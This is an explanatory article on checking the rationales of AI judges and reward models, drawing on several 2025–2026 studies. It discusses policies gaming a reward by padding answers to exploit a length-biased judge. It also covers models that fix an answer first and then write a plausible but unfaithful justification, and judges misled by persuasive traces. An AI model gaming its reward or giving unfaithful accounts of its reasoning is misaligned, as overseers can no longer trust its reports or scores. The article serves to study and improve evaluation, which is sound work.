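# Checking the reasoning of AI judges and reward models against evidence

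## What a judge claims and what it can be checked against

A reward model is a program, usually a language model, that scores another model's answers during training. Developers use one during reinforcement learning, which comes after a language model has learned to predict text. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can score some answers without a reward model, by running code against tests or comparing a sum with an answer key. There is no such test for a condolence letter or a piece of advice, so the reward model replaces the people who would otherwise have to read and rate every answer.

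Many recent reward models write out an argument before they give a score. A judge is a language model that evaluates responses, whether it was trained for the job or only prompted. It writes its reasons first, called the rationale, and then its verdict, which is a preferred response, a score, or a ruling of correct or incorrect. A judge is a generative reward model when developers train it to write a rationale and use its verdicts as rewards for another model. Some claims in a rationale can be false even when the verdict is right. To find them, we need to know what kind of claim each one is, because claims about a text, history or good manners have to be checked against different evidence.

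### From judgement to reward

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of the field, define a reward model as a function that takes a problem and a response, sometimes with extra context such as a reference answer, and returns a number reflecting the response's quality. The policy, meaning the model in training, learns to make that number large. In their formulation, training maximises

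$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response that the policy $\pi_\theta$ writes, $T$ its length in tokens (words or word fragments) and $r_t$ the reward at token $t$. The last term penalises the policy for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Only the numbers $r_t$ enter the formula. In this setup a judge's reasons reach the policy through the score or not at all.

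The older kind of reward model outputs only a score. Its builders take a language model, replace the component that predicts the next token with one that returns a single number, and train it on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. The usual loss is $-\log\sigma(R(p,\tau^+)-R(p,\tau^-))$, where $R$ is the model's score, $p$ the problem, $\tau^+$ the preferred response, $\tau^-$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's, regardless of whether people preferred it for its accuracy, tone or brevity. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressing such different judgements into one number leaves the model prone to rewarding length or formatting instead of substance. The score also comes with no reasoning for an outsider to inspect.

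A generative reward model gives the outsider a text. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges that receive an instruction and two responses, write out their thoughts, and then name the better response. The thoughts came to include lists of criteria, the judge's own attempt at a reference answer, second looks at whether each response was correct, and comparisons between the two. Any of these can go wrong, and a mistaken reference answer can spoil everything after it. Yet the training reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, with a stricter version that paid only if the judge chose correctly in both orders of presentation. Neither version scored the thoughts. This is outcome-only training: it rewards the right verdict and ignores the reasoning. (The word "generative" has a looser use too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026)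 applies it also to models that return only a probability and write no reasons.)

Rewards also differ in whether they score a whole response or each step. An outcome reward scores the whole response at its last token, with $r_t=0$ for every earlier token. A process reward model scores each step $\tau_i$ of a solution given the steps before it, $r_i=R(p,\tau_{1:i-1},\tau_i)$. Outcome rewards are easy to compute where a checker exists, but they do not show which step caused a failure. Step rewards do, though *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they are harder to collect and easier to exploit when badly specified. A high step score also does not always mean that the step is correct. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how likely it is to lead to the right final answer, and a correct step can score poorly on the second.

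Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human preferences in 2017, and Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries in 2020. By 2022 the method was a common way to make chat models follow instructions. Step scoring developed in mathematics, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces it to work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023. Zheng and colleagues popularised prompting a chat model to act as a judge in 2023. Trained judges that write reasons followed in 2024, and judges trained by reinforcement learning followed in 2025. In early 2026, several groups turned to studying the quality of the reasons.

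### The solution trace and the rationale

This constructed case is small enough to check completely. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened and how old it was in 2000. Answer A is "1889, so 111". Answer B is "1887, so 113". A judge prefers A and gives four reasons: B puts the opening in 1887; the tower opened in 1889; the age B gives is therefore two years off; and A explains why 1887 is a common mistake.

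There are two pieces of reasoning here, the judge's rationale and the solution trace, which is the reasoning inside the response being evaluated. B's trace is a date followed by a subtraction. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explicitly distinguishes process reward models, which supervise a solver's steps, from its own method, which supervises the judge's comparison. A reader can infer little about one text from an error in the other. B's trace contains a wrong date, but the judge's report of that date is accurate. A's trace contains no errors, but the judge's one false claim is about A.

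The two texts also need different corrections. An outcome reward would give A full marks and B none. A step reward could penalize B's date and accept its subtraction, which is correct for the year B started from. Both rewards would teach the policy something about dates without correcting the judge.

### Kinds of claim and the evidence for each

Checking usually starts with splitting a text into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check one at a time. These claims fall roughly into five kinds.

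| Kind of claim | Example from the constructed case | Evidence that can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation about a response | B puts the opening in 1887 | The response itself; for an agent's work, also its files and logs |
| Fact about the world | The tower opened in 1889 | A reliable document |
| Calculation | 2000 − 1887 = 113 | Redoing the sum, or running code |
| Inference | B's age is therefore two years off | The premises, and whether the conclusion follows from them |
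| Value judgement | A is the more useful answer | An agreed standard and people's reasons, and then only in part |

Observations and facts are easy to confuse because a judge often describes and assesses a response at the same time. Sun and colleagues instruct their checking model to separate the two. The checker compares a claim about what a response contains or omits with the response itself. To check a claim that the content is correct, it must work out the answer independently, without treating the response's own assertion as proof.

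Most observations are simple to check, but not all. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the instruction "count limit 100". Human experts noted that one response never names the product, which a text search confirms. They also noted that it exceeds the limit, but a program can check this only after someone decides what the limit counts. The experts counted characters and included hashtags, which puts the first slogan at 119. Without hashtags it has 95 characters, and if the user meant words, all four slogans together are within the limit.

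For facts, the problem is more often that the judge hasn't been given the evidence. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the ordinary judge as $\hat{y}=J(x,C)$, where the verdict $\hat{y}$ is computed from the thing under evaluation, $x$, and any supplied context, $C$. If neither contains the current prescribing information for a drug, the judge can assess a claimed dosage only from memory. The same limit applies to some observations. When a software agent reports that it fixed a bug, the report may read well even though the code still fails, and only running the code or inspecting the files will reveal the failure.

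Value judgements are also hard to check because only parts of them are factual claims. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user confides that a presentation went terribly. One response offers sympathy and a short list of suggestions; the other explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practise more. The reference judgement rates the first higher for its empathy and calls the second clinical and insensitive. Anyone can confirm that the second response contains the wording being criticised. But no document can establish whether that wording is insensitive, or how much insensitivity should count against accurate information about anxiety.

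A written standard narrows the gap between what a judge claims and what can be checked. Sun and colleagues assign weights to criteria. For code and science questions, correctness gets 0.40 and following instructions gets 0.25, while for general conversation each gets 0.30. A response that wins on correctness, loses on following instructions and ties on everything else comes out ahead by 0.15 under the first weights but level under the second, even though the observations are the same. A checker can establish whether a verdict follows from the weights, but the weights themselves are a choice. Liu and colleagues add that an explicit list of criteria can miss an important requirement or include an irrelevant one, and then mislead even when the feedback reads fluently.

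The other available evidence is the reasons people give, but people disagree. Wang and colleagues asked three annotators to label each of 350 creative-writing comparisons and kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. For a separate test set, they broke human reasons into atomic ones, keeping the concrete, evidence-based reasons and removing generic subjective statements. This filtering makes the reasons far easier to match but leaves out some of what people were judging.

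### Grounding, inference validity, coverage and faithfulness

Grounding is whether the evidence cited or supplied for a claim supports it, and inference validity is whether the claim follows from the claims it draws on. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, show the difference with the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. If the question put to the model gives 1955 as the year he died, the statement is ungrounded. If earlier steps include the premises that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the statement is invalid, because those premises imply 1955. One sentence can fail both tests. B's "so 113" is valid because it follows from 1887, but ungrounded because 1887 is wrong.

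Sun and colleagues score both questions from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores, so a claim needs both support and sound logic. They also cap each conclusion's score at that of the weakest claim it depends on. The cap is sensible, since a flawless deduction from an invented fact should earn no trust. But grounding doesn't guarantee truth, because a claim can match its source exactly and still be false if the source is wrong.

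Coverage is whether a rationale addresses the differences that should decide the verdict. In the example of the failed presentation, Lai and colleagues imagine a judge that picks the sympathetic response because it uses bullet points. The response does use bullet points, so the observation is grounded, and the verdict matches the reference. But the rationale never mentions empathy. Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with an unsound justification "spurious correctness", and they found it even in strong commercial models. Checking coverage involves some of the uncertainty of value judgements, because someone first has to decide which differences matter.

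Written reasons are faithful, in the sense used here, if they are the reasons that actually produced the output. Lee and Hockenmaier report that most authors instead use the word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which grounding and validity already cover. A judge might favour whichever answer it reads first and then write an entirely true account of that answer's merits. The account would be unfaithful, but checking it against documents and arithmetic would find no errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish faithfulness.

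### Checking the Eiffel Tower rationale

The judge's first claim, that B puts the tower's opening in 1887, can be checked against B's text alone. The claim is true regardless of when the tower actually opened, because B does give that date.

Checking the claim that the tower opened in 1889 requires an outside source, because the two answers disagree on the date. A reference work confirms 1889. If the judge was given only the two answers, it made the claim from memory, and nothing in the material supplied supports it, even though it is true.

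The claim that B's age is two years off is an inference with a missing premise. The two dates differ by two years, but the ages differ by two only if B subtracted correctly. B did, since 2000 − 1887 is 113. The correct age is 2000 − 1889, or 111. If B had mistakenly written 111, this claim would be false even though the first two would still be true.

The claim that A explains why 1887 is a common mistake is false, because A's whole text is "1889, so 111". The claim is about what A contains, so A is the only relevant evidence. A careless checker who searched for the year would find that construction of the tower began in 1887, which explains the mistake, and might pass the claim.

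The rationale covers the difference that should decide between A and B, and its argument against B still holds without the invented praise for A. Outcome-only training would give the same reward whether or not the rationale included that praise.

The false claim can also bear much more directly on the verdict. Sun and colleagues give an example where the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. One response correctly gives about 6.62 hours. The other divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. In one sampled judgement, the judge picked the right response but called the five-minute answer "factually correct". It justified its choice largely by presentation and by the chosen response's use of the standard rounded value for the speed of light.

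## Why a correct verdict does not show that the reasoning was sound

The judge that called a five-minute answer "factually correct" still picked the right response, so outcome-only training would have given it the full reward. Sun and colleagues show algebraically that an outcome reward depends only on how often the judge is right.

### What the outcome reward measures

Let $\xi$ stand for everything the judge receives: the request, the two responses and the evaluation criteria. The judge, which is $\pi_\theta$ in this formula, writes a rationale $r$ and a verdict $v$, and $v^\star$ is the verdict in the answer key. The reward is 1 when $v=v^\star$ and 0 otherwise, so its expected value on one comparison is the probability of the right verdict, summed over every rationale the judge might write:

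$$\sum_r \pi_\theta(r,v^\star\mid\xi)=\pi_\theta(v^\star\mid\xi)\sum_r \pi_\theta(r\mid\xi,v^\star)=\pi_\theta(v^\star\mid\xi)$$

The probability that a judge writes a particular rationale and reaches the right verdict is the probability of that verdict times the probability of the rationale given the verdict. Summing over all possible rationales leaves only the probability of the right verdict, because the probabilities of the rationales given the verdict add up to 1. The average of this probability over all comparisons is the judge's accuracy. If the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right, two judges that are right equally often therefore earn the same expected reward, even if one always cites the faulty calculation and the other always cites bullet points.

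This leaves room for a shortcut, which *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes for models that solve problems. The model guesses or retrieves the answer first, then writes a plausible justification for it.

### Lucky verdicts

Suppose a judge has to pick the better of two responses. It reasons soundly on 60% of pairs, always reaching the right verdict there, and guesses on the other 40%, where half its guesses are right. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, but a quarter of its correct verdicts (20 out of every 80) are guesses.

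It isn't possible to work backwards from the 80%, because a judge can do better than a coin toss without reasoning soundly. If the people who wrote the answer key tended to prefer longer responses, always picking the longer one might be right 70% of the time. When a judge reasons soundly on a share $s$ of pairs and is right on a share $g$ of the rest, its accuracy is $s+(1-s)g$. These combinations all give 80%:

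| How often the judge is right without sound reasoning | Share of pairs it judges soundly | Share of its correct verdicts without sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 25% |
| 60% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 33% | 58% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% |

Showing each pair in both orders, and counting only the pairs that the judge gets right both times, removes some of the lucky successes. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict by sound reasoning on 60% of pairs and guesses at random on the other 40%. It guesses right both times on only a quarter of the guessed pairs, so its score falls from 80% to 70%, and the share of successes without sound reasoning falls from 25% to 14%. The test doesn't correct for a preference for length, because the same response is longer in either order.

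### Whether outcome rewards favour sound reasoning anyway

The algebra shows that the reward cannot separate two equally accurate judges, but it doesn't show that training will produce bad reasons. A judge writes its rationale before its verdict, so if sound rationales lead to correct verdicts more often than unsound ones, rewarding correct verdicts should indirectly encourage sound rationales. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this for models that solve problems. Their proof concerns GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of outputs for one prompt and calculates each output's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

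Let $p$ be the probability that the model reasons soundly on a given prompt, $\alpha$ the probability that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for unsound reasoning. With a large group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

Training therefore favors sound reasoning whenever $\alpha>\beta$. If a judge reasons soundly in 60% of its attempts at one pair and guesses in the rest, then $p=0.6$, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. The average reward is 0.8 and $\sigma$ is 0.4, so sound rationales get an advantage of +0.5 and guesses get −0.75 on average. A lucky guess gets +0.5, the same as a sound rationale, and an unlucky one gets −2, so training discourages guessing only through the guesses that are wrong. If unsound reasoning were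 right 90% of the time, the average advantages would shrink to about +0.2 for sound reasoning and −0.3 for unsound reasoning. At $\alpha=\beta$, both would be zero.

Wen and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, arguing that pre-training gives models strong logical habits. They also have evidence from mathematics, where they compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training and counted a success only when both the reasoning and the answer were correct. The trained model did better at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024, although they relied on a smaller model, backed by manual checks, to judge the reasoning.

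The result probably carries over only weakly to judges. A judge choosing between two responses has a $\beta$ of about one half even before it learns any shortcut, whereas a mathematical answer is harder to get right by luck. Wang and colleagues in fact found that judges' agreement with human reasons declined under outcome-only training.

### How an error spreads through dependent steps

An AI judge might compare two answers for the Eiffel Tower's age in 2000, 111 from A and 113 from B. If it dates the tower's opening to 1890 instead of 1889, it will calculate an age of 110, call both answers wrong, and correctly prefer A, but only because 111 is closer to 110. The wrong age follows logically from the wrong date. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) calls this kind of error an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in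 isolation but rests on a false premise. A checker that looks at each step alone will miss such errors. If ten steps each build on the one before and the third is wrong, the checker will report nine good steps, when only the first two are free of the error.

A common way to estimate the chance that a whole chain of reasoning is correct is to multiply the confidence in each step. Ten steps at 95% give 60%, and twenty give 36%. This assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. Without that assumption, the chance for ten steps could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 50% if no chain contains more than one error, because the ten risks of 5% then add up, and 95% if all the errors fall in the same chains. The usual alternative is to take the lowest step confidence, which is the highest estimate for the whole chain that the step confidences allow.

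Real errors do not seem to be independent. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, studied tasks in which a model must track an exact state through a series of operations, and found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely. This clustering makes the true chance of an error-free chain higher than the product of the chances that each step is correct. They also argue that the error rate grows as the chain gets longer, so extrapolating from short chains overestimates accuracy on long ones. GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles that needed 10 moves. At a constant error rate it should have solved about 47% of those that needed 30 ($0.78^3$), but it solved 34%.

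The probabilities for each step can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent if each one is the probability that a step is correct given that every earlier step was correct. Those probabilities are hard to obtain, and Guo and colleagues fitted their error model to overall accuracy instead of measuring them.

Multiplying the step scores can also pick a different solution from taking the lowest one. Ten steps scored at 0.9 have a product of 0.35 and a minimum of 0.9. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.5 have a product of 0.46 and a minimum of 0.5. The second solution, despite its doubtful step, wins on the product but loses on the minimum. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) notes that Lightman and colleagues found the two rules about equally good at picking solutions, and both remain in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of models trained to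 classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for models that return other real-valued scores. Neither rule suits a score that estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. For such scores, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using the last step's score, because it already reflects everything before it.

Another weakness of products is that they fall with every added step. If ten steps each score 0.95, deleting one raises the product from 0.60 to 0.63 when the other scores stay the same, even if the deletion leaves a gap in the argument. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured this effect by deleting a step from one solution, rescoring the solution and putting it back among 32 candidates. It compared the product with the geometric mean, which corrects for length by taking the $n$th root of the product of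 $n$ scores. In all 14 combinations of scoring model and benchmark, the deletion changed the winning solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points and was statistically significant in 11 combinations.

When a Qwen model scored unedited solutions to 500 school mathematics problems, the two rules chose different solutions for 121 of the problems, yet each rule got 447 answers right. You can't see this disagreement from the accuracy figures, though Zheng cautions that a different choice is not necessarily a worse one.

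### The cost of false alarms

Checking every step can lead to correct solutions being flagged, because checkers also make mistakes. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, the chance that it flags at least one step of a fully correct 20-step solution is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. For a five-step solution it is 23%. A training reward that rejected every flagged rationale would therefore push a judge to write fewer steps, whether or not the missing ones mattered.

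Suppose the judge with 80% accuracy writes 20-step rationales, and the checker catches every unsound one. Out of 100 pairs, the judge reaches 60 correct verdicts through sound reasoning and 20 by luck. The checker rejects all 20 of the lucky verdicts' rationales and about 38 of the sound ones, so about two thirds of the rationales it rejects are sound. The roughly 22 that pass are all sound, which may be good enough for choosing training examples, but that number is far too low to serve as an estimate of how often the judge reasons well.

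Lowering the false-alarm rate for the whole solution to 5% would require a rate of about 0.26% per step. One way to get close is to flag a step only when two checkers both find an error. If the checkers' mistakes are independent, this lowers a 5% rate per step to 0.25%, but it also misses more real errors, since two checkers that each catch 80% of errors will both catch only 64%. Similar models are likely to make the same mistakes, so adding a second one would prevent far fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

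### Sound reasons and faithful reasons

Even a perfect checker could not show whether the reasons influenced the verdict, so sound reasons can still be unfaithful. Reasons can also be faithful but unsound, as they would be if the judge with the wrong opening date really did prefer A because of the date 1890.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two related properties in models that solve puzzles. They tested whether a model used its reasoning by cutting the text off at each token, forcing an answer, and comparing the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full text. A score near zero means the reasoning made almost no difference. They tested whether an outsider could follow the reasoning by removing the answer from the text and asking a second model to work it out, once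 with the question and once without. The text passed if the two answers agreed. This second test is lenient because a text can pass even if it skips necessary steps or includes false ones.

Yu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 tasks with an outcome reward. The first score fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17. On 18 tasks the first score ended below 0.1, which they interpret as the model's answer being effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Where both scores ended low, training the model to answer without reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training it with reasoning. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument, because an outcome reward can encourage good reasoning only where reasoning helps to get the answer right.

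### Whether a reward needs more than accuracy

A developer could argue that a judge with accurate verdicts is a good reward whatever reasons it writes, because the policy never sees them. This is correct for a fixed set of responses, since replacing every reason while keeping every verdict would leave the policy's training unchanged. The argument would also hold throughout training if the judge stayed accurate on everything the policy went on to write.

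However, developers usually measure accuracy on a benchmark, whose responses may be quite different from the policy's. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that benchmark accuracy can then be misleading. How a judge reaches its verdicts affects how its accuracy changes when the responses change. For example, two judges from the table above are both 80% accurate. When they don't reason soundly, one tosses a coin and the other picks the longer response, which is the better one 70% of the time. Suppose the policy learns to pad its weak answers, so that the longer response is better only 30% of the time. The second judge's accuracy falls to 53%, while the first's stays at 80%.

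Accuracy can also be insufficient for a reason that better rationales would not fix. Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses correctly. A model can rank them perfectly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow and work less well than training with a much less accurate one.

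Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the reference judgement, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. They then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

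The experiment is good evidence against choosing a judge by benchmark accuracy alone. It is weaker evidence for Lai and colleagues' conclusion that spurious reasons cause the collapse, because the two judges also differ in size and training, and may differ in how widely their scores vary. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference judgements and decided which rationales matched them, so the mismatch rates depend heavily on one model's standard for a good reason.

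## Experiments on how unchecked reasoning changes a verdict

Lai and colleagues compared two judges that differed in size and training as well as in their reasons, so their experiment could not isolate the effect of the reasons. Other researchers keep the judge the same and change only the reasoning it reads or has to write.

### The same answers with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the same answers twice, once alone and once with the solution trace. The judges replied "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without giving reasons. The questions came from Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (combining facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH500 (competition mathematics). Tu, Ni and Bi tested ten judges on the first three datasets and six on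 MATH500. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote all the answers.

Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were correct. When Qwen3-8B judged these answers itself, it accepted 57.8% of them after seeing only the answer and 88.0% after also seeing the reasoning trace. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers with the trace, 18.8% instead of 43.0%, and the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

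The study's "overconfidence" figures count the wrong answers a judge accepted as a percentage of all answers, so they understate the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted. Qwen3-8B's figure was 38.2% without the trace and 65.8% with it. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of the wrong answers without the trace and 86% with it. The table gives this converted percentage for five of the judges.

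| Judge (Natural Questions) | Wrong answers accepted, without → with trace | Correct answers rejected, without → with trace | Agreement with the truth, without → with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 79.4% → 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
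| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

Tu and colleagues class seven of the ten judges as weak, based on their size and skill at answering questions. All seven accepted more answers when they saw the trace, and agreed less with the truth. Agreement fell most for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had been the most accurate of the ten judges when it saw only the answers.

Claude's gain from the trace is less impressive than it looks because most of the answers were wrong. A judge that rejected every answer would have been right 76.8% of the time, slightly more often than Claude was without the trace. With the trace, Claude caught more wrong answers but also rejected 44% of the correct ones. If half the answers had been correct and Claude had made errors at the same rates, it would have been right 74% of the time instead of 81%.

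The wording of the prompt may account for some of those rejections. "Uncertain" counts as a rejection, so a judge that becomes less sure after reading a hesitant trace gets the same score as one that finds an error. But hesitation can be useful evidence. In one trace, Qwen3-8B mentions that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer, as the year Toyota came to the United States, but it answers 1958.

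On GSM8K, 94% of the answers were correct, so a judge could score 94% by accepting everything. With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepted 99% of the answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, up from 12 without it. Its agreement rose from 75.2% to 94.6% even though it caught fewer wrong answers.

A fairer test used 70 correct and 70 wrong answers from MATH500, so a judge that accepts or rejects every answer scores 50%. Five of the six judges did worse with the trace. Qwen3-14B fell from 80.0% to 56.4% and GPT-4o from 95.7% to 90.0%, while the sixth judge, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 52.9% to 63.6%.

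On HotpotQA, the weak judges again accepted more answers and agreed less with the truth. Claude's results on that dataset are unusable. Its published acceptance and overconfidence figures are identical to Llama-3.1-8B's, and its agreement with the trace (78.4%) and share of correct answers wrongly rejected (21.8%) add up to more than 100%.

The effect also depended heavily on which model wrote the trace. DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, got 46.4% of its Natural Questions answers right, and all six judges became far less accurate when they saw its traces. Claude's agreement fell from 90.0% to 55.8%. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 12% to 63% for Claude and from 17% to 87% for GPT-4o. Claude's gain also disappeared with traces from two larger Qwen models. Its agreement did not change with one and fell by 2.6 points with the other.

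Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's wrong answers come with more plausible and better-structured traces. If so, a judge's resistance depends on how persuasive the policy's traces are, and results for one judge and policy may not apply to another pair. Newer judges might not be misled by these traces, but newer policies may also write more convincing ones. The experiment also can't show how well a judge would resist if it could reason before its verdict, as generative reward models do.

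### How a coherent trace misleads a judge

Qwen3-8B was asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" is and answered Amanda Kessel, but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. The trace first places the song on *American Idiot* instead of *21st Century Breakdown*, then describes Kessel as a fan who took part in the video and had a connection with the band. The story is consistent, so a judge checking for contradictions would find none. To catch the error, the judge would need information about the song or the people in the video, either from its training or from a search.

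Coherence is evidence of a correct answer only if wrong answers come with coherent traces less often. In terms of odds, the rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{coherent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{coherent})}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{coherent}\mid\text{correct})}{P(\text{coherent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a judge gives an answer a 50% chance of being correct, and the policy writes coherent traces for 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A coherent trace should raise the judge's estimate only to 51%. If the judge instead puts the rate for wrong answers at 30%, its estimate will rise to 76%. A judge should therefore give coherence less weight as the policy writes coherent traces for more of its wrong answers.

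Tu and colleagues tested what judges respond to by editing traces for a different set of Natural Questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 44.8% correctly. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, and left the answers unchanged. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%, when the statements were at the start of the trace. The rates fell less when the statements were at the end, to 86.0% for Qwen3-8B and 39.2% for GPT-4o.

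These judges were not simply becoming more careful. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 24.4% of the answers with the original traces, so it rejected at least 45% of the correct ones. With the irrelevant statements at the start, it accepted 1.0% of the answers, so it rejected at least 97% of the correct ones.

The researchers then made some of the inserted statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. One false statement lowered Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate only from 61.0% to 58.8% and GPT-4o's from 18.4% to 13.4%, and adding more false statements had no consistent effect. Tu and colleagues conclude that both fluency and factuality matter to judges. Their evidence for fluency is much stronger, although what they call fluency here is closer to relevance. Ordinary traces rarely begin with facts about the solar system, so the experiment shows what can sway a judge but doesn't measure how often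 judges miss the errors that policies naturally make.

The experiment also raises the question of whether a judge assessing an answer should use the trace at all. Tu and colleagues point out that it would be a mistake to reject a correct answer because its reasoning is flawed. To report that an answer is correct but its trace is unsound, a judge has to give a separate verdict on each.

### When the judge has to explain itself

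A judge's own explanation can also change its verdict. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 13 judges to compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing them every pair in both orders. The main measure was inconsistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order. The experiment had two versions, one in which the judge explained itself before giving its verdict and one in which it gave only the verdict.

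When the answers came from six models of very different ability, 10 of the 13 judges were less consistent without an explanation. When all six answers came from the same model, which is closer to how judges are used in training a policy, seven judges were less consistent without an explanation and six were more consistent. Qwen3-30B's inconsistency rose from 41.3% to 64.9%, while that of one version of DeepSeek-V3 fell from 46.7% to 34.9%.

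Feng and colleagues interpret this to mean that weaker models need the explanation and the strongest ones don't, which only partly fits the results. The small GPT-4o-mini also became more consistent without an explanation, and GPT-5-Chat became slightly less consistent. Some of the models may also reason internally before they answer, so the instruction to give only a verdict may have removed their visible explanation but not their reasoning.

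Consistency does not guarantee correctness, since a judge that always picks the longer response is also consistent. Feng and colleagues found that models with less consistent verdicts tended to make more errors on two benchmarks with known answers. But they compared different models, which doesn't establish that a judge becomes more accurate when an explanation makes it more consistent.

Judges seem to be inconsistent partly because they change their criteria from pair to pair. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Debate did not reliably reduce inconsistency. When Feng and colleagues had copies of a model debate the answers in roles such as critic and scientist, the inconsistency of Qwen3-4B rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on the easier comparisons and from 38.6% to 65.1% on the harder ones. Qwen3-30B also became more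 inconsistent on the easier comparisons, but less inconsistent on the harder ones.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether programs met their written requirements, without letting the models run the code. The programs came from more than 700 tasks in three benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, so the study could score each verdict as right or wrong. One prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, another for the verdict followed by an explanation, and the longest for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program.

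| What GPT-4o had to write | Correct programs rejected, HumanEval | Correct programs rejected, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 26.2% | 35.9% |
| Verdict, then explanation | 58.5% | 74.1% |
| Verdict, then explanation and fix | 73.2% | 87.9% |

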